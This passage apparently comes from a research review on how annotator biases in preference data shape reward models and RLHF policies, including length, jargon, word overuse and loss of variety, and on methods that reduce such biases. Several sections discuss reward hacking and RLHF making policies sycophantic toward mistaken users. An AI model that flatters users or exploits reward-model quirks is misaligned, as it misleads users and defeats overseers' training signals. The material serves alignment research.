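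A correlation of 0.72 means that length explained much of the variation in the reward model's scores. That would happen if the model had learned little else, so it doesn't show that the model had exaggerated the preference for longer answers. The WebGPT reward model was only 61.5% accurate. Singhal and colleagues found that its most confident predictions, right or wrong, tended to favour the longer answer, and that most other comparisons barely affected the model. They suggest that reward models rely too heavily on a small set of easy comparisons in which the longer answer won.

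To test whether the labels were responsible, the researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's, and language-model judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time. This is good evidence that the imbalance in the Stack labels had lengthened the answers.

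Results on the other datasets were less clear. On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62 after balancing, perhaps because other features correlated with length still predicted the labels. On WebGPT, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

The judges also made it hard to tell whether RLHF had improved anything besides length. Singhal and colleagues trained some policies without a reward model, rewarding them only for coming close to a target length. These policies beat the starting models 56–64% of the time, about as often as policies trained with ordinary RLHF. The KL penalty may have helped by discouraging the model from padding its answers with repetition.

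Ferrara and colleagues later found a similar increase in answer length when they trained models with DPO on the human labels in MultiPref. The 500-million-parameter policy wrote 96 more tokens per answer than its starting model, and the 8-billion-parameter policy wrote 68 more. About half of the increase disappeared when the researchers added a separate parameter to absorb the annotators' preference for length, so the labels probably caused at least that half, although DPO could lengthen answers for other reasons. The labels may also have affected the starting models, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the answers that most annotators preferred.

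The same experiment shows the limits of the amplification formula. MultiPref's annotators favoured formatted answers about as strongly as long ones, so the formula predicts a similar amplification for formatting. But the share of answers with formatting rose only from 58% to 62% in the smaller policy and from 56% to 57% in the larger one, changes small enough to be due to chance.

The policies had learned the preference for formatting, because the scores implied by their probabilities predicted labels better when two answers differed in formatting. But the preference had little effect on the answers they wrote. One possible reason is that DPO trains on recorded answers, so it can widen the score gap between a formatted answer and an unformatted one without making the policy write either. The formatting rate was also adjusted for length, which would hide any extra formatting that came with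 longer answers.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied reward models' preferences for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. Ordinary answers are a poor test of these preferences, because a longer answer may also contain more information. The researchers therefore made pairs that were meant to differ in only one feature:

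1. GPT-4o answered a question.
2. A language model rewrote the answer to add more of the feature. For jargon, a sentence about healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".
3. The language model rewrote this version again without the feature.
4. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions and set the original aside, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

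They made 100 such pairs for each feature and had three people judge each pair. They then tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, and three commercial language models acting as judges.

The study measures skew, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature. It also measures miscalibration, the share in which the model and the majority of people choose differently. (Elsewhere, calibration usually refers to whether predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.) A model that guessed at random would score 50% on both.

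The reward models' average miscalibration was 39.4%, so their choices matched people's only somewhat more often than chance. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people favoured lists nearly as much, and the two sets of choices differed on only about 15% of those pairs. A high skew may therefore match what people want, so it is not a fault in itself. On jargon and vagueness, however, the models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

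Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork to trace these preferences to the training data. When only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, that answer won 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The researchers conclude that reward models magnify small imbalances in their training data.

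The edited pairs provide causal evidence about the reward models, because adding jargon raised the score unless the rewriting also changed something else. But the link to the training data is a correlation, and it fits some features better than others. People's preferences on vagueness were about the same in the training sample as on the edited pairs, where the reward models' scores often contradicted them, so an imbalance in the labels doesn't explain the models' bias on vagueness very well. All four reward models were also trained on the same collection, so the study can't show how different labels would have changed their behaviour, or how much of the bias came from pretraining.

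The researchers then tried to remove the biases with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds comparisons designed to contradict a shortcut. They found training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, while keeping the other answer labelled as preferred. They fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs, mixing in some ordinary comparisons from LMArena to keep the data from becoming too artificial.

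Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference in skew between models and people fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. The reward models' scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points, compared with only 3.4 for length.

For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so the new data overcorrected them. The method makes this likely because the answer with the feature loses in every added pair. This is useful training for jargon, but it misleads the reward model about lists, which people often like. A developer needs to know how much people value a feature before training against it.

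The improvement shows that comparisons can weaken a bias, but it doesn't prove that comparisons created it. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't train any policies, so they couldn't check whether the corrected reward models would lead to plainer or more specific answers.

### "Delve" and other favourite words

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.2 to find out when in training this overuse begins. Both versions were given the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts and asked to continue the text. Meta had only pretrained the base version, but had also tuned the Instruct version with DPO and other methods. The Instruct version used the verb "underscore" 29 times as often as the base version. It also made more use of 28 of the 32 words that earlier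 studies had linked to AI writing.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They had the Instruct version write many abstracts from the same notes and selected 30 pairs in which the abstracts were similar in length but one had many more of the words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire annotators in the Global South. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of the words.

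This preference is less certain than it appears. The main test treats every choice as independent, although each participant judged up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its reported figures imply a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, so the true preference could be 50%. The very strong significance reported for this analysis comes from comparing the average with zero rather than 50%. Not all the words helped, either. When the richer abstract contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time. The researchers had already removed abstracts containing "delve" because so many people now associate it with AI.

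Even if the preference is real, it alone is too small to explain the change in Llama. A 52.4% preference gives a score gap of 0.10, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6 when β is 0.1. That factor covers all the differing words in an abstract together, while "underscore" alone became 29 times as common. Meta's annotators may have had stronger preferences, or Meta may have trained more aggressively or in several rounds.

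Supervised fine-tuning could also have introduced the words, since the Instruct version went through that stage too. Juzek and Ward consider this unlikely because nobody has linked instruction tuning to word overuse, but their comparison can't rule it out. A better test would compare the same model immediately before and after preference training.

### Different annotators, different models

If labels reflect their annotators' tastes, models trained on different people's labels should behave differently. Ali and colleagues tested this using their ratings from Germany and the United States. They used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and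 had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, about seven times that difference. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Each difference appeared only in the quality participants had rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings showed no clear difference in emotional awareness from those trained on men's.

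Pretraining can't explain these differences, because the researchers trained the same starting models on each group's ratings. Chance might explain some of them, because each participant rated only five answers and the groups didn't rate exactly the same ones. All seven models learned from the same participants, so their agreement doesn't show that another sample of women and men would produce the same difference. The groups may also differ in age or other traits that affect their ratings. The experiment supports the claim that who labels the data can affect the model, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of gender, politics or ethnicity in themselves.

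Training on everyone's labels together makes such differences hard to see. As Ferrara and colleagues point out, a policy gets no information about who judged each comparison, so it can acquire only the average of the annotators' biases. If one group favours an attribute and an equally large group dislikes it to the same degree, their biases cancel out. Recruiting more varied annotators can therefore reduce biases on which people differ, but not those that nearly everyone has.

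### Agreeing with the user

Human preference data also contains a bias towards agreement. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such a bias makes a policy more sycophantic.

The one-in-ten example gave every long answer the same bonus, but in practice some answers that agree with a mistaken user score well and others score badly. Shapira and colleagues show that the ideal policy becomes more sycophantic if and only if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(score/β) than its correcting answers. When training is gentle, the result depends on which kind of answer has the higher average score. When training is strong, it depends mostly on the few highest-scoring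 answers.

Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time. Every answer that corrects the user scores 1. Of the answers that agree, nine in ten score 0 and one in ten is charming enough to score 2. With the KL penalty weight β at 1, training lowers the rate of agreement to 13%, because correcting answers score better on average. With β at 0.2, the rate rises to 79%, and almost all the agreeing answers are ones that score 2. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly trained policy, would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

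The change also depends on how often the starting model already agrees with the user. If it almost never does, training has few such answers to reinforce. A model that assigns high probability to the correct answer is therefore harder to make sycophantic, even with a biased reward model.

The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief to each, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They then had a model write 64 answers per question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the endorsing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

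On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of candidates. On the other prompts, it made agreement less common. The researchers had measured the scores on a different model's answers, so this was a real prediction. A policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised model.

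This is good evidence that a reward model's preference for agreement reaches the policy, but it doesn't show which labels, if any, produced that preference. The theoretical argument that reward models learn it from labels assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any preference. The evidence on reward models is mixed. Those tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues preferred flattering answers no more often than people did. The commercial language models they tested preferred them about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so some sycophancy could come from using language models as judges.

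Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers may choose answers that agree with the prompt more often when they wrote the prompt themselves. Someone with a mistaken belief may reject a correction because they think it is wrong, even if they don't want flattery. HH-RLHF, PRISM and LMArena all collect labels from the people who wrote the prompts. Nobody appears to have tested the idea, but a developer could do so by asking other people to judge the same answers.

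### Loss of variety

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that annotators tend to choose answers to which a base model gives higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. A perfectly accurate reward model would learn this bias, and more labels wouldn't remove it.

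A small typicality bias can have a large effect. Suppose a model writing stories gives its heroine one favourite name 20% of the time and each of 20 other names 4% of the time. Annotators slightly prefer the favourite name because it is familiar, and choose it over any other name 54% of the time. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy uses the favourite name 55% of the time. If the developer repeats the training from that policy, the share rises to 86%.

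Real models do narrow in this way. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu, who measured variety at successive stages of training and found that supervised fine-tuning preserved it but DPO reduced it. After preference training, Liu sampled several answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For 40–79% of the questions, all the answers meant essentially the same thing.

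This suggests that the preference training stage is responsible, but typicality bias isn't necessarily the cause. Any difference in scores makes a policy concentrate on the best-scoring answers, even if annotators judge only quality. On a factual question, giving the same correct answer every time may be an improvement. To isolate the bias's effect, researchers would have to train on labels with and without it and compare the results, as Ferrara and colleagues did with names.

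Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always preserve variety, either. In the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, it could leave answers too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data. A model's writing can also change without a matching change in its judgment. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that training after pretraining made models' writing more predictable but hardly affected how much they favoured predictable writing when judging other text.

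## Which methods keep a reward model from relying on quirks?

Several methods change how a reward model learns from human labels without changing the labels themselves. They work best on errors that vary between models and on habits unrelated to the prompt. None of them can reliably remove a preference that nearly every annotator shares, because learning that preference helps the model predict the labels. Removing it requires information from outside the dataset, such as the judgment of a person who reads a list of the annotators' apparent preferences and strikes one out.

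### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines. For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five models on the same comparisons with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. They didn't give each model its own part of the data, as PEPO does, because models trained on less data performed worse. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

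- the average
- the minimum, meaning the lowest of the five scores
- the average − λ × the variance of the scores

Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 1. Four of them give a second answer 0, and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6. The second answer has the higher average, 1.2, so a policy trained on the average would learn to exploit the fifth model's mistake. But the second answer's minimum is 0, and with λ at 0.5 its penalised score is 1.2 − 0.5 × 5.76 = −1.68. The first answer scores 1 under either rule, so both rank it higher.

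A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of people, and the researchers flipped 25% of them in most experiments. They then used each ensemble of reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. With flipped labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum score or penalising variance between the scores did not. Compared with a typical single model, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% without flipped labels and up to about 75% with them. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation when combined with a KL penalty weight of 0.01. A single model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, which also limited real improvement.

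Randomly flipped labels are a favourable test for an ensemble because, unlike annotators' habits, they contain no general rule for all five models to learn. If 60% of labels favour the longer of two equally good answers, every model learns a reward gap of about 0.41 in favour of the longer one. Because the models agree on this bias, the variance penalty does not correct it, and their minimum reward is as biased as their average.

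In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found this problem with human labels. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, then fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task. For each task, the 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same held-out accuracy. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more often and tended to overrate each other's choices.

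Ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run. On Reddit summaries, summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs reached 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles also did better when the judge was a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, but the results showed more overoptimisation.

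Taking the minimum was generally worse than averaging in these experiments. It also needs an extra step, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the minimum is always that model's score. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

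Reinforcement learning exposed errors that all the reward models in the ensemble shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After the policy was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. The researchers explain that ensembles are good at detecting uncertainty about borderline answers but not about answers far from the training data, where every model can be wrong in the same direction. A slight preference for lists in the labels may also have contributed. If lists made up 8.4% of preferred answers and 7.6% of rejected ones, a list would beat an answer without one about 53% of the time, and policy training can magnify a preference of that size.

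Few developers can afford five pretraining runs. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper ensembles whose members share one pretrained model and differ only in their final layers or adapters, with adapters giving better protection. But members that share a pretrained model are more likely to make the same errors. An ensemble can protect a policy from errors specific to one training run, but not from quirks that every member picks up from the labels or the pretrained model.

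### Pairing answers across prompts

A reward model can often predict a label without using the prompt, for example by choosing whichever answer has bold text. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) makes this shortcut less useful by adding comparisons that include answers written for other prompts. It labels an answer written for the prompt as better than one written for another prompt, and labels two answers written for other prompts as a tie.

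Suppose a dataset has two prompts, one about boiling eggs and one about tides. Each has a preferred answer with bold text and a rejected answer without it, so bold text wins every comparison. The table shows all the pairs the method can make for the egg prompt.

| Pair | Label | Result for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| Bold egg answer, plain egg answer | Bold egg answer wins (the human label) | Win |
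| Bold egg answer, plain tides answer | Bold egg answer wins | Win |
| Plain egg answer, bold tides answer | Plain egg answer wins | Loss |
| Bold tides answer, plain tides answer | Tie | Tie |
| Bold egg answer, bold tides answer | Bold egg answer wins | Both are bold |
| Plain egg answer, plain tides answer | Plain egg answer wins | Neither is bold |

In the five added pairs, bold text wins once, loses once and ties once, so it no longer predicts the label. The developer doesn't have to know in advance that bold text is a problem. The same pairs would also counter a bias toward long answers or a particular opening phrase.

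Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on these pairs removes the influence of such features, but the example shows how a reward model could still favor bold text. It could give an answer 10 points for addressing the right question and add one point for bold text only when the answer is relevant. It would then fit all six labels and still prefer bold text whenever both answers are on topic, as they are in RLHF. The added pairs rule out a preference for bold text regardless of relevance, but the method relies on the model not learning this more complicated rule.

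To test the method, the researchers started with 700,000 comparisons from public datasets. For each one, they drew on two other prompts to produce 14 extra pairs, most of them very easy. They took a random half of these extra pairs and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's prediction missed the target by at least 0.2, for a total of 2.4 million training examples.

The new 9-billion-parameter reward model scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary one. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The difference was larger between policies trained with DPO on the two models' labels. Using the new model's labels raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 52.5% and shortened the average answer from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. The uncorrected win rate rose only from 41.1%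 to 43.3%, so most of the benefit came from getting similar results with shorter answers. ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, had a length-corrected win rate of 48.3%.

The researchers also planted a quirk by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers. When they later put the phrase before randomly chosen candidate answers, the new reward model picked those answers less often than the ordinary one did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the cross-prompt pairs effective. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) consider this kind of augmentation coarse. They combine pairs of off-topic answers labeled as ties with counterfactual edits that change one aspect of quality at a time.

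Pairing across prompts can't remove a quirk that depends on the prompt. Flattery is an example, because whether an answer agrees with a user depends on what that user said. A reward model that favours agreement would still predict the human labels, and the added pairs would rarely contradict it. Errors from careless clicks also remain, since the original comparisons keep their labels.

### Limiting what the score can depend on

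An ordinary reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers and calculates the score as a weighted sum. Many faint cues can add up to a large difference. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, restrict this sum to factors that can't be negative:

score = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θₖΦₖ

Here θ measures how strongly each factor appears in an answer, and Φ is the factor's weight, which is the same for all answers. Training fits the human labels while pulling θ and Φ towards a distribution concentrated near zero, so only a few factors should affect each score. The model also learns a range for each value of θ and Φ instead of a single number and samples from that range during training, which discourages it from relying on precise values that might be noise.

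Duan and colleagues argue that this structure gives accidental cues a weight near zero. But the labels still determine which factors get weight. If annotators consistently reward long answers, even a model with few factors is likely to keep length, because it takes up only one factor. Limiting the number of factors should work better against many cues that each correlate weakly with the labels by chance.

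The results with noisy labels fit this expectation. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels and trained reward models with 2 billion parameters. The table compares their method with ordinary training and with *Regularizing Hidden States*, which continues to train the reward model on text generation while it learns to score answers. Each cell gives held-out accuracy followed by the RewardBench score.

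| Starting model and number of comparisons | Ordinary | *Regularizing Hidden States* | Bayesian non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 40,000 | 66.0%, 61.1% | 71.1%, 65.0% | 71.8%, 67.6% |
| Gemma 2, 40,000 | 71.2%, 67.5% | 75.1%, 78.8% | 74.6%, 80.6% |
| Gemma, 400,000 | 69.5%, 67.3% | 75.3%, 69.8% | 74.4%, 70.5% |
| Gemma 2, 400,000 | 74.5%, 76.4% | 75.2%, 75.8% | 77.4%, 79.5% |

The Bayesian model beat ordinary training every time, but the older method achieved much of the same gain and had higher held-out accuracy in two of the four cases. However, the Bayesian model added only 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model, whereas an ensemble of five multiplies the compute required.

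The evidence on length is mixed. Duan and colleagues tested the models on RM-Bench Hard, where the worse answer in each pair is longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 with ordinary training to 0.12, but accuracy rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The new model still gave the worse answer a higher score in most pairs, so weakening the overall correlation with length was not enough to make it score the better answer higher.

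A developer who already knows which quirks to remove can edit a finished reward model. *HARVE* (2026) starts with pairs that contrast a good answer with one containing a feature that a policy might exploit. From these it finds the directions in the model's internal representation that correspond to such features. If w is the list of weights that turns the representation into a score, and u is one of these directions with length 1, the edit is

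new w = w − (w · u)u

Movement along u then no longer affects the score, with no further training. The edit made all eight reward models tested more robust and preserved their general ability. However, it can remove only quirks that the example pairs illustrate. If u also represents something people value, such as a helpful list, the edit removes that too.

Changes to the loss function haven't consistently improved strong reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared several reward models derived from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One variant with a modified loss scored 95.0% on RewardBench, compared with 94.3% for the original Skywork model. Averaged over seven benchmarks, however, the variant scored 71.0% and the original 71.2%, and the other modified versions also scored below the original. The researchers note that this result covers only one family of models. A 0.2-point difference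 doesn't show that the new loss did harm, but the result gives developers little reason to expect a better loss to make up for flawed data.

### Turning comparisons into principles people can edit

Other methods put the preferences into words, so that a person can decide which ones to keep. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse a technique called constitutional AI, in which a language model labels comparisons according to written principles. Their method starts with the labels and works out the principles:

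1. Show a language model each comparison and its label, and ask for rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group rules with similar meanings.
3. Keep one rule from each group.
4. Have a language model apply each rule to every comparison. The rule can favour either answer or be irrelevant.
5. Discard rules that are wrong more often than right or that apply to less than 10% of the comparisons. Rank the others by correct minus incorrect votes and keep the top few.

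A language model can then use the list to label new comparisons. If the list includes a rule favoring longer answers, the developer can delete it before the model labels anything.

The researchers tested whether the rules carried information from the labels by reversing the human preferences in a small dataset, so that a language model's own judgment would usually be wrong. Without the rules, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With rules extracted from 65 comparisons, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on new comparisons. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same rules, so the method depends on a model that can follow instructions it would normally reject.

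This experiment shows that a short list of rules can reproduce some preferences, but it doesn't show that deleting a rule removes a habit. A rule in favour of "detailed" answers could bring back the preference for length. When the rules don't settle a comparison, the language model falls back on its own preferences, which may include the same habit. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the list loses information and that different lists could explain the same labels equally well. Such a list is most useful for catching broad habits that people can recognise and name.

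Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct what a system infers from their choices. In their film experiment, if someone chose a moving science-fiction film over a comedy, the system might suggest that this person loves emotional depth and likes science fiction. Some participants could accept or remove each suggestion, and others could change its strength. The system used these corrections as a starting point for estimating how much each quality mattered to that person, and later choices could override them.

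Letting participants accept or remove suggestions raised accuracy on new choices by 4.5 points for moral dilemmas but had no clear effect for films (−0.7 points). Adjusting the strength helped in both cases, by 2.3 and 2.6 points. Participants preferred the corrected summary of their tastes even in the film experiment where it predicted their choices no better. A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that the correction is right, which fits Wu's finding that people will explain choices they never made.

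Corrections like these can add information that a label lacks, such as the fact that someone chose a long answer for its content, but they can't remove a habit the person is unaware of or considers reasonable.

### Testing for reliance on quirks

Developers usually choose held-out comparisons at random, so the test set has the same annotators, answering models and kinds of prompt as the training set. A quirk that helps a reward model in training therefore also raises its test score. A better test uses comparisons from an annotator, answering model or kind of prompt that was kept out of training.

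The first option is to hold out annotators, as Geva and colleagues did, and test the model only on people whose labels it wasn't trained on. The drop in accuracy from a random split indicates how much the model relies on knowing particular annotators. InstructGPT's reward model was about 3 percentage points less accurate on new annotators than on familiar ones. If both groups were equally predictable, about an eighth of its advantage over guessing came from that familiarity.

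Holding out answering models is just as important, because the reward models trained on PRISM had learned which models usually win. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that accuracy is highly sensitive to changes in which model wrote the answers. For example, Llama models tend to write a few structured steps, while Qwen models write at greater length. When a different policy wrote the answers, the scores implied by DPO lost up to 7% more accuracy than the scores from separate reward models. A developer can leave one model's answers out of training, then test on pairs where that model wrote both answers. Recognising the author's style can't help on those pairs, just as it can't help in RLHF.

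Edited pairs test one feature at a time. *reWordBench* (2025) made small changes to the text that should not affect which answer is better, and found that all the top models on RewardBench were brittle. Language models made some of the edits, so a few may have changed the meaning. *HARVE* tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of exploitable feature, and every model failed severely on some kinds. Unlike a held-out split, edited pairs can reveal a habit that all annotators share, as long as someone thinks to test for it.

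A reward model may also do well because it has already seen the test prompts. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are real users' requests that had not been published before. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common evaluations and collected answers from 20 models. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but part of the drop comes from the format, which requires them to rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. One Skywork model fell from 93.1% to 71.8%. If it beat each wrong answer independently 93.1% of the time, it would score 0.931³, or about 81%, so the format alone could explain more than half of its drop.

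RewardBench 2 also has 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, by a margin larger than any gap between the correct colours. If "red" scores far above "green", the model has learned a preference unrelated to the question.

A high score on a single benchmark doesn't show that a reward model avoids quirks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. The Skywork researchers found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% didn't consistently improve results on other benchmarks. They also traced 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench to the same base model or very similar training data. A quirk in that data could affect most of the top models, and comparing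 them with one another would not reveal it.

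## Can AI feedback stretch a small set of human labels?

AI feedback, meaning preference labels from a language model, can stretch a small set of human labels up to a point. It is far cheaper than human labelling, but a language model's mistakes follow patterns, so buying more of its labels mostly reinforces the same mistakes. A small share of human labels can correct many of them, though the corrected data will still reflect habits that the human labellers share.

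Developers combine the two sources in four main ways.

| Approach | What people supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | Instructions | Nothing corrects the labeller's habits |
| AI labels guided by human examples | Labelled comparisons for the model's prompt | A few annotators' habits can spread |
| Routing | Labels for comparisons the model probably got wrong | Consistent errors look like correct labels |
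| Statistical correction | Labels for a representative sample | Little gain unless the AI usually agrees with people |

### AI labels on their own

According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Bai and colleagues introduced AI feedback in 2022 with a reward model that learned harmlessness from a language model's labels and helpfulness from human labels.

How well AI labels work without human help depends on the task. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) started from GPT-4o labels that agreed with the human labels about 75% of the time on HH-RLHF and 79% on Reddit summaries. They trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with the starting model's. On summaries, the policy trained on AI labels won 59.2% of the time, almost as often as the one trained on human labels (60.2%). On HH-RLHF, the policy trained on AI labels won only 49.2%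 of the time, compared with 55.7% for human labels, so the AI labels brought no visible improvement over the starting model.

Adding more AI labellers helps less than adding more people, because language models tend to make the same errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points to evidence that a large panel can have only a few effective votes. If n votes have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the standard formula is

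effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 32 models and a correlation of 0.5, the panel is worth fewer than two independent votes.

### Showing the labeller human examples

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, describes an attempt to extend human judgments with AI. The researchers gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or answers in over 99% of these comparisons.

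For each comparison, a language model first described the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a user would want from the answer, and how to judge the pair. Annotators then checked a seed set, correcting both the descriptions and the labels. They could use search engines and other language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers call the labels that people checked "gold" and those from language models "silver".

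They then repeated these steps for eight rounds:

1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and keep the checkpoint that best predicts the gold ones.
2. Find gold comparisons that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and search the unchecked pool for similar ones. A wrong prediction brings in up to eight new comparisons. A correct prediction with probability p brings in up to 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 60% brings in four and 95% brings in one.
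3. For each new comparison, find similar gold comparisons and put up to eight of them, with their labels, into the prompt of several language models. Each model answers several times, and the researchers combine the answers within each model and then across models.
4. Add the new human labels to the gold set and the new AI labels to the silver set.

The rounds covered fewer than a million comparisons. To filter the rest automatically, the researchers trained a second reward model on gold labels only. They kept a comparison if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the eight rounds or the language models' label. This cut the 40 million comparisons to 26 million.

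An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the resulting data averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. When the researchers reversed the labels on the discarded comparisons and added them to the training data, the average rose to 88.6%. In a check on random samples, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

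### What the human labels added

The Skywork team tested the parts of this process separately, mostly within the first round. Filtering new comparisons with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points over AI labelling without them.

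The researchers also ran all eight rounds without human guidance on an earlier and smaller version of the data. With no filtering, the final score was 72.2.

| | Filtered | Filtered, with discarded labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing the discarded labels helped only when people had guided the filter, presumably because an unguided filter discards many labels that were right.

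The human labels that improved the reward model most were made with AI help. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved it by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written descriptions, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. The three sets of labels covered different comparisons, and reward models trained on those subsets had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the unaided labels may not have helped at all. The experiments support careful checking by people with good tools much more than ordinary unaided labeling.

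The same problem affects a comparison of labelling methods in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Language models given retrieved examples matched 93% of the gold labels on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, while people without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. But people produced the gold labels with AI help, which gives AI-assisted methods an advantage.

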